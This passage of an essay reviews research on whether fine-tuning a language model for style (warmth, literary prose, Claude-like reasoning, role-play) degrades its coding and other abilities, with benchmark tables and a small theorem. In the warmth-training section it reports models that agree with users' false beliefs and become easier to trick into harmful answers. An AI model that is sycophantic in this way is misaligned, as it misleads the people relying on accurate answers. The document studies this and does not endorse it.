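| Teacher's thinking, student's final answer | 47.90 | 24.36 | 12.50 | 69.06 |
| Student's thinking, teacher's final answer | 35.33 | 21.39 | 14.01 | 64.48 |
| Student, with the teacher's answer in view | 51.50 | 19.26 | 14.22 | 62.29 |
| Student unaided, best of five attempts | 54.55 | 26.06 | 18.32 | 66.77 |
| TESSY | 62.87 | 36.69 | 25.43 | 70.10 |

The strongest result for the view that unfamiliar style harms coding comes from TESSY. It turned a 14-point loss on LiveCodeBench-V5 into an 8-point gain, even though most of the text still came from the teacher.

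### The trouble with self-distillation

The student's scores also fell when it was trained on solutions it wrote itself, which is an objection to the idea that an unfamiliar style does the damage. In this version, known as self-distillation, the student wrote both the thinking and the final answer after seeing the teacher's answer. Its score fell to 51.50 on LiveCodeBench-V5 and 14.22 on OJBench, and on LiveCodeBench-Pro it did even worse than it had with the teacher's own solutions.

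Huang and colleagues reply that self-distillation can teach a reasoning model shortcuts, and they cite other researchers who found the same drop. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies maths and explains the drop more fully. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 800 correct solutions unaided, at about 12,000 tokens each, and another 800 with the solution in view, at about 2,000 tokens each. Training the model on the unaided set lowered its score on AIME 2024, a competition maths test, from 54.79 to 51.04. Training it on the other set instead lowered the score to 20.21.

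The two sets differed greatly in how much doubt they expressed. Kim and colleagues counted ten words, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe". In a separate comparison on 100 problems, the model used them 182.5 times per response when unaided and 8.8 times when it could see the full solution. A model trained on the confident text learns to write as if it already knew the answer, which doesn't help when it has to work the answer out. To test whether the words themselves matter, Kim and colleagues penalised the model for using them during reinforcement learning. Its responses became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under self-distillation.

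This explanation largely resolves the objection. Self-distilled text uses the student's vocabulary but doesn't match how the student writes when working through a problem. Training on the student's best unaided attempts, which do match, left its coding scores almost unchanged.

TESSY treats "wait" as irrelevant to solving the task. If suppressing the word lowers maths scores, then it helps the model solve problems, and TESSY draws the line between style and capability in the wrong place. This is more worrying than the original claim for someone who wants better prose, because an editor might well want fewer of the other words on Kim and colleagues' list, such as "perhaps", "actually", "seems" and "might". Removing them from a model's essays is probably harmless, but fine-tuning could also remove them from its reasoning.

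The effect isn't universal. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-distillation shortened reasoning and raised scores in chemistry and on LiveCodeBench. They think doubt matters less when the problems are few or repetitive. The LiveCodeBench experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, so its gain is weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar code.

### How much of the TESSY result is style?

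One reason for caution is that TESSY's result depends heavily on who writes the final answer, which contains the finished program. When Huang and colleagues had the teacher write the final answers in TESSY's data, the OJBench score fell by 13.58 points, to 11.85. Alternating between teacher and student only during the thinking therefore gained just 3.1 points over using the teacher's solutions alone. Having the student write only the final answers gained 3.8 points, and doing both gained 16.7. LiveCodeBench-Pro shows the same pattern. If each unfamiliar linking word added its own separate damage, the combined gain should have been close to the sum of the two smaller gains, 6.9 points.

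Length may also explain some of the harm. The teacher's solutions were on average 7,594 tokens longer than TESSY's, and the tests cut reasoning off at 40,000 tokens. A student that had learned to reason at the teacher's length could have reached that limit before finishing. On OJBench, the teacher itself scored 11 points below the solutions written by the TESSY pair at that limit, but slightly above them with a limit of 64,000. Length can't explain all of the harm, however, since the lowest LiveCodeBench-V5 score, 35.33, came from training on the student's own thinking with the teacher's final answers.

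The features of training data that harm coding are not easy for a reader to notice. Huang and colleagues also asked the teacher to imitate Qwen3-8B's style, and its final answers looked very similar to Qwen3-8B's to a human reader, but the student's coding still dropped sharply. They suspect that the teacher's long thinking section is hard to change with this kind of instruction. In their closing remarks, they name a broader cause than style: whether the training data were on-policy.

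The harm also varied with the student model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a weaker reasoning model, improved from 34.73 to 38.32 on LiveCodeBench-V5 when it trained on the teacher's solutions alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B had been trained more thoroughly and so had more to lose. If so, fine-tuning a better model calls for more care. Using a small adapter did not prevent the harm in this setting, where Qwen3-8B lost more on LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench with a rank-8 LoRA adapter than when training updated all its weights.

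### A proof that correct examples can cause wrong answers

Experiments on large models always leave other explanations open. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a model simple enough to analyse completely and proved that fitting a teacher's style can cause mistakes by itself.

Their model receives a list of numbers $x$, which stands for the prompt, and outputs a single token. The tokens fall into two classes by meaning, with $M$ tokens in each. For the question "What is 2 + 2?", one class might contain "4" and "four", and the other "5" and "five". The teacher always outputs a token from the correct class but may produce some wordings more often than others.

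Each token $a$ has its own weights $w_a$, and its score is $w_a \cdot x$. Liang and colleagues split the weights into the average for the token's class $b$, called $\alpha_b$, and the remainder, called $\beta_a$:

$$w_a \cdot x = \alpha_b \cdot x + \beta_a \cdot x.$$

The first term is the semantic part, which every wording of an answer shares. The second is a style offset, which favours one wording over another. The offsets within a class sum to zero.

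The model outputs whichever token scores highest, so each class competes through its best wording. The right class wins only if this quantity is positive:

$$D = (\alpha_{\text{right}} - \alpha_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot x + \max_{a \in \text{right}} \beta_a \cdot x - \max_{a \in \text{wrong}} \beta_a \cdot x.$$

Suppose the right class leads by 0.4 on the semantic part. Its best style offset is 0.1, and the wrong class's best is 0.6. Then

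$$D = 0.4 + 0.1 - 0.6 = -0.1,$$

and the wrong class wins by 0.1. With two wordings per class and the wrong class's average set to zero, the scores are 0.5 for "4", 0.3 for "four", 0.6 for "5" and −0.6 for "five". The model answers "5".

Converted to probabilities, the scores give the two wordings of the right answer 56% in total, compared with 60% without the style offsets. Those two wordings split their share almost equally, while "5" has about three-quarters of the wrong answer's share. As a result, "5" beats "4" by 34% to 31%, even though the model still gives the right answer more probability overall.

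SFT can produce offsets like these from correct examples. Take a model with no style preferences at the start. The average first training step changes a token's style weights by

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho_a - \frac{1}{M}\right)\mu,$$

leaving aside the direction in $x$ that determines the right answer. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\rho_a$ is how often the teacher picks token $a$ when its class is right, and $\mu$ is the average prompt of the new task. In effect, $\mu$ is whatever the new prompts have in common. Suppose the teacher uses its favourite wording 90% of the time in one class and 60% in the other. With two wordings per class, the bracket is 0.4 for the first favourite and 0.1 for the second. On any prompt that resembles the new task, the first favourite gains four times as much score, and it does so even when its class is wrong.

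The main theorem assumes that the model starts with no errors on an old task and no preference between wordings. It also assumes that the new task follows the same rule for what is right, that its average prompt isn't zero, and that the teacher's style preference is stronger in one class than in the other. Each update averages over all possible prompts, so the result doesn't depend on sampling luck. Under these conditions, SFT causes some errors on both tasks for any training time up to a certain limit, while reinforcement training that rewards every correct wording equally causes none.

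The guaranteed amount of error is larger when the teacher's preference is stronger, the model's initial lead is smaller, or the old task's prompts are more like the new task's. The effect of prompt similarity is mildly encouraging for coding, because requests for Python and requests for short stories have little in common, though they may not be as far apart inside a real model.

Liang and colleagues also simulated eight tasks in a row, with six wordings per class. When they approximated the averaged updates with large samples, SFT made errors and forgot earlier tasks at every learning rate they tried, while reinforcement training did neither. The difference disappeared when they removed either suspected cause, the teacher's favourite wordings or the nonzero average prompt. With only 25 training prompts per task, however, SFT still did worse after these changes, so style preferences aren't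 its only problem.

The theorem doesn't predict how much damage to expect in a language model. Even in the simple model, the errors shrink towards zero on both tasks with small enough steps and long enough training. This model is linear, can't change how it represents a prompt, and gives answers only one token long. The last restriction is probably the most important, because choosing the wording of a one-token answer also means choosing the answer. In a real program, a preference for commas over em dashes rarely competes with the choice between `<` and `<=`. A real assistant also starts with strong style preferences, whereas the theorem assumes the model starts with none.

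### Training models to sound warm

Training a model to prefer some kinds of wording can also change how it behaves. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this for conversational tone in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, instructing it to make them sound warmer but keep the meaning and the facts, and checked a sample of 50. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

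The warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a higher figure of 10 to 30 points, but this average is for plain questions. The average increase rose to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user sounded sad.

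Standard benchmarks detected almost none of this. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. However, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models easier to trick into harmful answers.

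Ibrahim and colleagues suspect the cause is how people write. People who want to sound warm often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns their wording may also learn to avoid disagreement. The model might still be capable of giving the right answer but fail to give it, which is different from forgetting. They didn't test coding, but the same habit would cause problems there if, for example, a programmer wrongly blamed the parser for a bug and the model didn't correct them.

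To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the extra errors, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style and trained three of the five models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions. The warm models' replies were shorter than the original models' (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect of warmth training from 7.4 points to 7.0.

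Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, made stronger claims than the later *Nature* version. Its cold control covered two models, and it concluded that the drops "specifically stem from warmth transformation". The *Nature* version adds GPT-4o, puts "can" in the title, and says that warmth-related changes "probably drive" the drops.

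The cold control also changed the model's style but did little or no harm, which suggests that the damage came from warmth in particular rather than from style tuning in general. If the study is right, the damage depends on what other changes come with a style, and a user would have to check this for each style separately.

### Was it the warmth?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, responded directly to the warmth study and included a coding test. They rebuilt the study's training set at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, in three versions. The first kept ChatGPT's original replies, the second made them all warm, and the third matched the tone to the topic. If warmth causes the harm, a model trained on the original replies should not show it.

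It wasn't. The original replies cut DeepSeek-R1's score on GSM8K from 82% to 55%, and the warm ones cut it to 59%. On HumanEval, the tone made little difference:

| HumanEval, % solved | Untuned | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 | 44 | 47 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 63 | 61 | 66 | 63 |

Each score is based on only 164 problems, so its standard error is nearly 4 points, and most of these differences could be noise. Qwen3-8B's loss of 12 or 13 points is less likely to be noise because it appeared in three separate fine-tunes. Shi and colleagues attribute losses of this kind mainly to a mismatch between long conversations with ChatGPT and the short tasks in the tests.

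Still, training on the original replies also teaches a style, because the Qwen model learns to write like ChatGPT, as models did in the 2023 imitation experiments. The result is evidence against warmth as the cause, but it is consistent with the claim that learning another model's style harms competence. It is also consistent with the claim that training on any off-policy text does the same harm, and this experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

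The two studies may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models with at least 32 billion parameters and used far less data than Shi and colleagues, who trained models of about 8 billion. Perhaps heavy training hurts a small model whatever the tone, while the effect of tone becomes visible in a large model after light training. The tests also differed, since Shi and colleagues scored the medical questions and the common misconceptions as multiple choice, where a model has less chance to be agreeable instead of accurate.

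A second experiment by Shi and colleagues comes closest to showing that tone alone can affect coding. They collected 4,803 prompts that resembled the tests more closely, though none of the categories they list is coding. GPT-4o answered every prompt twice, once in a warm tone and once in a tone that suited the subject, such as a direct one for maths, logic and law. Llama's HumanEval score rose from 43% to 50% after training on the warm answers and fell to 32% after training on the subject-matched answers. This 18-point gap in favour of the warm tone is too large to be explained by the small number of problems. But the other two models showed gaps of only 1 and 3 points, and GPT-4o wrote the two sets of answers separately, so their content may have differed too.

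Some tone experiments report no damage. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), about 100 examples were enough to make over 90% of a model's replies conversational, and the replies became more similar in meaning to the expected ones. This similarity is a weak test of competence, because a reply with one wrong number can be very similar to the right one. If the expected replies were also conversational, the change of tone alone could have raised the similarity score.

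One plausible reason for Llama's drop is that the more direct answers taught it to say too little. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes a clear case of this in three assistant models fine-tuned on 9,600 questions with short answers, although that training was meant to teach facts rather than a tone. The models began to answer everything in about one sentence. Their scores fell by 35 points on average on four benchmarks that require a written answer, while their MMLU scores, which were calculated from the probabilities of the answer options, changed by no more than 3 points. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose replies had shortened most also tended to lose most on a test of following instructions (rank correlation 0.77). A style dataset of brief, punchy replies could have the same effect on code, where a correct answer often has to be long.

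## The case that the cost depends on the model and the ability tested

The third view is that style tuning has no typical level of harm, because the effect depends on the model and the ability tested. The same training can badly damage one model and barely affect another, or weaken a model's ability to follow instructions while leaving its factual knowledge intact. If so, users would have to test their chosen model on the work they plan to give it.

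The evidence for this view covers many models and abilities, but little of it concerns prose style. The largest study used legal and medical data, and the best-documented hobbyist example involved teaching a model a reasoning style. Developers who train on literary prose often publish scores only for the finished model, so readers can't tell how much the training lowered them.

### CapTrack

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured what seven open models lost when adapted to law or medicine. It defines forgetting as any systematic change that makes a model worse to use, and it sorts abilities into three groups. CAN is what the model can do when prompted well, including maths, code, reasoning and work in other languages. WILL is what it does by default, such as how readily it answers and the length and format of its answers. HOW is how reliably it carries out instructions,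 including calling outside tools, producing valid JSON and handling requests that run over several turns. The tests come from 28 existing benchmarks.

The researchers fine-tuned three Qwen 3 models, two Llamas and two Gemmas, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. All had already been trained as assistants. The researchers used SFT (which they call instruction fine-tuning) on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000 preference pairs, or SFT followed by DPO. About half of the data was legal or medical, and the rest was general material that included some coding. They trained every model for one pass through the data with the same settings.

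They report each result as a relative change from the starting model:

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{before}}} \times 100\%.$$

A fall from 90 to 85 therefore counts as −5.6%, and a fall from 50 to 45 as −10%. This makes strong models look a little more stable than weak ones that lose the same number of points.

SFT did much more damage than DPO, with an average change of −12.66% compared with −2.43%. When Thede and colleagues matched the two methods on number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size, DPO's average change was still only −2.71%. DPO doesn't seem to have done less harm by teaching less, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved on a set of legal tasks by 15% with DPO and by 10% with SFT.

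On average, DPO does less harm than SFT, but the better choice for tool use, which matters for coding agents, depends on the model. SFT reduced the Llama models' tool-use performance by 7.2% and left Qwen's mostly stable, while DPO reduced Qwen's by 5.3% and left Llama's mostly stable.

The three families also reacted very differently to the same SFT run. These are the results for legal data, averaged over the models in each family:

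| Change after SFT | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, maths and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
| Reasoning | −8.2% | fell | little change |
| Work in other languages | −29.4% | little change | fell |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Key points covered in answers | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

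No model family did best on every ability. Gemma lost the most in the category that includes code but, unlike Llama and Qwen, kept its ability in other languages. Larger models were not consistently more stable, and Thede and colleagues found no clear size trend for code in particular.

Good results on the usual tests did not rule out losses elsewhere. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. But its score for work in other languages fell by 16.4%.

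The strongest support for the third view is a calculation the researchers did mainly to check that their tests weren't redundant. For every pair of abilities, they looked at whether the training runs that hurt one also tended to hurt the other. The median absolute correlation was 0.21, and 67% of the pairs were below 0.3, so a loss in one ability was a poor guide to a loss in another. Measurement noise lowers correlations and probably explains some of this weakness, but it is unlikely to explain all of it when the runs differed as much as SFT and DPO did.

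### What carries over to style

A style fine-tune would probably also cause uneven losses, but the percentages in the table don't apply to it, because the training data taught law and medicine and included general examples that a collection of novels would lack. Thede and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tülu 3, a large general-purpose training set, and found no consistent advantage over the legal data, with some abilities declining less and others more. Removing the general examples from the legal data also had mixed effects. The subject matter doesn't seem to be the main reason for the losses, so there's little reason to expect fiction to avoid them.

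The study also shows that style can change a lot when nobody is trying to change it. After legal training, Llama and Gemma gave answers that were more than a third shorter and had far fewer bullets and emojis. CapTrack's scoring counts both changes as forgetting, though many people who make style fine-tunes would count them as success. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can be welcome. Anyone who used their method on a style fine-tune would have to leave out the measures that the training was meant to change, or the average would count the intended changes as forgetting.

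Qwen kept most of its abilities, but this result is harder to interpret because its style also changed little, with answers only 3.4% shorter. All the models were trained with the same learning rate, so Qwen may simply have changed less than the others, as Mercity's "effectively frozen" adapter did. A developer who wants Qwen to write differently would have to train it until its style changes, and its losses might then be closer to Llama's.

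Other experiments suggest that Qwen isn't especially safe. Qwen3-8B got worse at coding in both the TESSY experiments and the follow-up to the warmth study, while Llama-based models held steady or improved. The ranking of model families can therefore reverse with different training data, as I would expect if the third view is right. This makes it unsafe to choose a family from CapTrack's table without testing it.

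CapTrack covers a broad range of abilities but provides limited evidence about coding. It tests code only with HumanEval and MBPP, two similar sets of short problems, and the first row of the table averages those scores with maths and knowledge scores. CapTrack does report that maths scores partly recovered when DPO followed SFT, while the effects on code were less consistent. It doesn't test agentic coding, in which a model runs commands and edits files over many steps.

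### Jackrong's Claude-style models

An independent developer called Jackrong has published several Qwen models fine-tuned to imitate the style of Anthropic's Claude in their private reasoning rather than their prose. *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-v2* (2026), or "v2", is a LoRA fine-tune of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on about 14,000 samples of Claude-style reasoning. Most were maths, word problems, logic and general knowledge, with no emphasis on code. Qwen tends to think at length about simple questions, and Jackrong wanted it to set out a short numbered plan instead.

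In Jackrong's tests, the reasoning became about 24% shorter and the HumanEval score stayed at 96.91%. The score on HumanEval+, which checks the same programs against more test cases, fell by 1.24 points, and the MMLU-Pro score fell by 7.2. The model card also lists 31.6% more correct solutions per token, but this restates the 24% reduction, since 1 divided by 0.76 is 1.316.

The HumanEval result alone is weak evidence that the new reasoning style did no harm, because a model that already solves nearly every problem has little room to show a loss. Suppose all the problems are equally hard and training cuts the odds of solving each one by 40%. A model that began at 50% would fall to 37.5%, or about 20 fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems, while one that began at 96.9% would fall only to about 95%, or three fewer. The standard error at 96.9% is about 1.4 points, so a 2-point loss would be easy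 to dismiss as noise.

These results don't prove that v2 lost coding ability. The drop on HumanEval+ is about two problems, which could be chance, but the result is also compatible with quite serious harm. The drop on MMLU-Pro could come from less reasoning on hard academic questions.

Jackrong, in *Qwopus3.5-27B-v3*, later retested v2 with a longer limit on how much text the models could produce:

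| Problems solved, out of 164 | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (starting model) | 157 | 155 |
| v2 | 156 | 152 |
| v3 | 160 | 157 |

Jackrong attributes the changed scores to the limit, which affects how many answers get cut off. A tight limit favours whichever model reasons more briefly, so it could have hidden a small loss in v2. The first test may also have left out two problems, since a score of 96.91% is impossible on 164 problems but matches 157 out of 162. In any case, the gaps between the models are too small to rank them with confidence.

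These scores have another problem for anyone who wants to use such a model as an agent. Jackrong checked the outputs by hand and accepted correct programs that had formatting faults, such as explanation mixed in with the code. That is reasonable for testing whether the model can solve the problem. But such faults are among the most likely side effects of a style fine-tune, and software that runs the code automatically won't correct them.

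Two of Jackrong's fine-tunes of the same starting model, both meant to tidy up its reasoning, seem to have affected the same ability differently. On MMLU-Pro, v2 scored 7.2 points below the starting model, while v3 scored slightly above it in outside tests cited on the v3 model card. The tests weren't identical, so the contrast may exaggerate the improvement. After releasing v2, Jackrong came to suspect that some of the reasoning samples were fabricated and had never come from Claude, and so trained v3 on more explicit reasoning that could be checked.

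The later *Qwopus3.6-27B-v2* starts from a newer Qwen model. It answered 306 of 350 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 297 for its starting model. Changes by subject ranged from a 10-point gain in physics to a 4-point loss in health. Each subject had only 50 questions, so the loss in health amounts to two questions. A table with many rows will always contain some gains and losses, and differences of a few points on 50 questions shouldn't count as evidence, even if they look like the variation the third view predicts.

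The same model solved 152 of 202 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in software projects. This test is much more relevant than HumanEval, but Jackrong gives no score for the starting model, so the result can't show whether fine-tuning harmed its coding. The notes on the run describe a failure that short problems would probably miss. Earlier fine-tunes had returned 78 empty answers because they got stuck in loops while reasoning. To fix this, Jackrong raised the temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, from 0.1 to 1.0, and the new model returned one empty answer. A user who ran one of the earlier models at a low temperature, as people often do for code, could have seen a large drop in coding performance, while a user who ran it at a higher temperature saw little or none.

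Hessling's *Qwopus3.6-27B v1-preview* reports a better-controlled comparison of an early version with its starting model. Both ran on the same hardware and in the same harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and relays its output. But the comparison used only 16 prompts, so only a very large change would stand out.

Even a true before-and-after comparison can mislead if the test is poorly suited to the starting model. *Qwen3.8 27B Opus Distill v2*, another Claude-style fine-tune, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The starting model scored 23%, slightly worse than guessing. Qwen's published score for the starting model is 89.2%, with its reasoning mode on and a different harness. The developer warns against comparing the starting model's two scores. Most likely, the test understated the starting model's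 ability, and the fine-tune partly overcame that problem.

### Prose, tone and role-play

Training for a conversational tone gives the clearest example of one style affecting models differently. Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, had a large Llama model answer each of about 10,900 questions twice, once like a friendly person and once formally. They then used DPO, with the same rank-8 LoRA settings, to train three smaller models to prefer the friendly answers. Volunteers chose the tuned model's answer as more human about 90% of the time for Llama and Qwen and 80% for Mistral.

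The table compares their results with those of two models trained on Gutenberg data, which hobbyists use to give models a more literary style. v000000 trained *Qwen2.5-14B-Gutenberg-1e-Delta* with DPO, and nbeerbower trained *Llama3.1-Gutenberg-Doppel-70B* with ORPO, a related method that doesn't need a copy of the starting model for comparison.

| Fine-tune | Style | IFEval, before and after | MMLU-Pro, before and after |
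|---|---|---|---|
| Human-Like Llama-3-8B | Conversational | 74.08 → 64.97 | 29.60 → 30.01 |
| Human-Like Qwen2.5-7B | Conversational | 75.85 → 72.84 | 36.52 → 37.76 |
| Human-Like Mistral Nemo (12B) | Conversational | 63.80 → 54.51 | 27.97 → 28.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Gutenberg-1e-Delta | Literary | not given → 80.45 | not given → 43.67 |
| Llama3.1-Gutenberg-Doppel-70B | Literary | not given → 70.92 | not given → 41.52 |

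Llama and Mistral each lost about 9 points on following instructions and nothing on MMLU-Pro. Qwen lost 3 points on following instructions, which may be partly noise. The average change was minimal, as Çalık and Akkus say, with a drop of at most 1.2 points for each model. But that average covers six tests, so it obscures the large instruction-following loss in Llama and Mistral. Instruction-following is probably the most important of the six for someone who wants a model to return only code, or to change one function and leave the rest alone.

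The losses also show that DPO with a small adapter isn't always safe, even though Çalık and Akkus chose a low rank to protect the models' abilities and DPO was the less harmful method in CapTrack.

The table has no coding scores because all five sets of results come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking whose six tests don't include code. That may be why hobbyists who relied on it seldom published coding results. Its maths test is no substitute, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.00 both before and after the tone training, so the test couldn't have shown a decline. Readers could look on the same leaderboard for the scores of the models that the two literary models started from, but those wouldn't cover code either. A newer literary adapter also comes with no assurance about coding. In *Inkling-Gutenberg-DPO-LoRA*, nbeerbower tells users to evaluate general instruction-following for their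 own application.

Role-play fine-tuning, which trains a model to speak as a character, also has mixed results. *RoleCDE* (2026) reports small gains and losses for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, except for a moderate drop by Llama on GPQA. *RoleMRC* (2025) compares several role-play models with the models they were fine-tuned from on nine general benchmarks and finds an average loss in only one, Peach-9B-Roleplay. These averages could hide a loss in one ability, as the average for conversational tone did.

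The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B got worse at tool calling, a loss that matters more to programmers, after Kuaishou GameMind Lab trained it to play characters from a fictional world. The lab used supervised fine-tuning on dialogues in which Claude played the characters, then reinforcement learning that rewarded short, correctly formatted and unrepetitive lines. Tool calling declined even though the lab had taken steps to prevent overfitting and had included tool calls in its simulated dialogues.

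To repair the damage, they had the original model write its own replies, then trained it to match the role-play model's token probabilities on those replies. They report that this kept the role-playing and recovered the general abilities. So with the same characters and starting model, the results depended on the training method.

KuaiRP tested more than style, because the developers also wanted the model to memorise facts about the fictional world. They found that with LoRA the model easily learned the format and the character profiles but few of those facts, so they trained all the weights. A developer who wants only a voice could use LoRA alone, perhaps with less damage, though the Çalık and Akkus results are a reason to check.

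Coding also involves several abilities, and training can affect them differently. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) follows a code model through ordinary assistant training that didn't target a particular style. The model's scores on different coding tasks rose and fell repeatedly during training. It started following instructions after a small amount of training, but infilling, where the model writes a missing piece in the middle of existing code, generally got worse over the long run. A programmer who uses a model for autocompletion and one who asks it for whole functions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same fine-tune.

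### Could one cause explain the variation?

Supporters of the other two views can accept these results and still object to the conclusion. A single cause can do different amounts of damage in different places. Suppose that the loss $L$ of model $m$ on ability $a$ depends on how far training moved the model, $d_m$, and on how sensitive that ability is to being moved, $s_a$:

$$L_{m,a} = s_a \, d_m.$$

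The cause would then be the same in every case, but it would do little harm to robust abilities and a lot to fragile ones. Easy tests and different learning rates would add variation unrelated to style.

CapTrack's results don't fit this simple version well, because losses in different abilities mostly didn't rise and fall together. Gemma lost far more than Llama on knowledge, maths and code, but far less on other languages. If training runs differed only in how far they moved the model, a run that moved it further would hurt every ability more. To fit these results, the sensitivity has to depend on the model as well as the ability, so $s_a$ becomes $s_{m,a}$. There may still be one cause, but predicting its damage requires first measuring how sensitive each ability is in each model, which takes the same kind of testing recommended under the third view.

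People who think style training does little harm have a better reply, that much of the variation comes from crude training. Antislop's FTPO caused little measured harm in models from three families, and KuaiRP's developers recovered abilities that their first method had damaged. If careful methods work on nearly every model, the bad results are a reason to train differently, not a sign that the outcome is unpredictable. I find this plausible for small changes such as removing overused phrases, but it hasn't been shown for training on literary prose and its effect on coding. Users who download a finished model also can't control how carefully it was trained.

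Those who think a new style damages competence can reply that the loss is always there but the tests are often too easy to reveal it. Jackrong's v2 fits that account, since it scored the same on the easiest test and worse on the harder ones. The gains are harder to reconcile with it. Some of Jackrong's other models scored slightly higher than their starting models, though the differences could be chance, and the Llama-based model in the TESSY experiments improved on contest problems after learning from a teacher with a different style. In that case, any loss from the new style was smaller than the gain from the content of the same data. Fine-tuning on a collection of novels would not offset the loss in this way, because the novels have no programming content.

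## Whether the harm comes from the style or from the training method

If a style fine-tune makes a model worse at Python because of the training method, a developer can change the method and keep the style. Better training will help only partly if learning the style itself caused the harm.

The training method clearly matters. In experiments from 2025, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a task lowered a model's other scores by more than 30 points, while reinforcement learning on the same task left them almost unchanged. But the wording of the training text also matters when the method stays the same. Both seem to affect the scores largely by changing how far training moves the model from its starting point. None of these experiments used literary prose, and few tested code.

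### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning (RL) has a model write answers, then makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with SFT by training Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval. Because forgetting under either method varies with the training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and forgetting.

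Models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) improved at the new task, and their scores on older tasks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced about as much improvement but lowered the older scores a lot, and in maths even a small gain came with a sharp drop elsewhere. The comparison combines the six benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was in code.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model $p_0$ and the tuned model $p$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

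$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p)\right].$$

This is convenient, because a developer can calculate it during training without testing any old abilities.

To check the prediction more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a tiny network to recognise clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Any even digit counted as a right answer for a picture of an even digit, so the training labels could include some right answers more often than others, much as a writing style uses some wordings more often than others.

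In this network, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%. Two sets of SFT labels with different preferences gave different trade-offs, but their results fell on the same KL curve.

Shenfeld and colleagues also identified the set of fully correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. This suggests that, at least in the small network, SFT did harm when it made the network copy an arbitrary preference among right answers, not because SFT is harmful in itself. That is a concern for style tuning, which aims to teach such a preference.

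### Why on-policy training stays closer

RL uses on-policy data, so it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives some of the time. Suppose a model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" half the time, "four" 10% of the time and something wrong 40% of the time. Keeping only the right answers and rescaling gives "4" a probability of 0.83 and "four" 0.17. If $P$ is the original chance of a right answer, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

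$$\ln\frac{1}{P} = \ln\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 0.51.$$

No other distribution that is always right has a lower divergence from the original. A teacher who always writes "four" is just as accurate, but copying that teacher gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest fully correct model. (The proof measures KL in the opposite direction from their forgetting curve. In the small network, that direction predicted forgetting almost as well.)

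RL also differs from SFT in that it can learn from wrong answers. One experiment tested whether this explained the result by comparing four training methods on the chemistry questions. The two on-policy methods forgot less than the two that used outside answers, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

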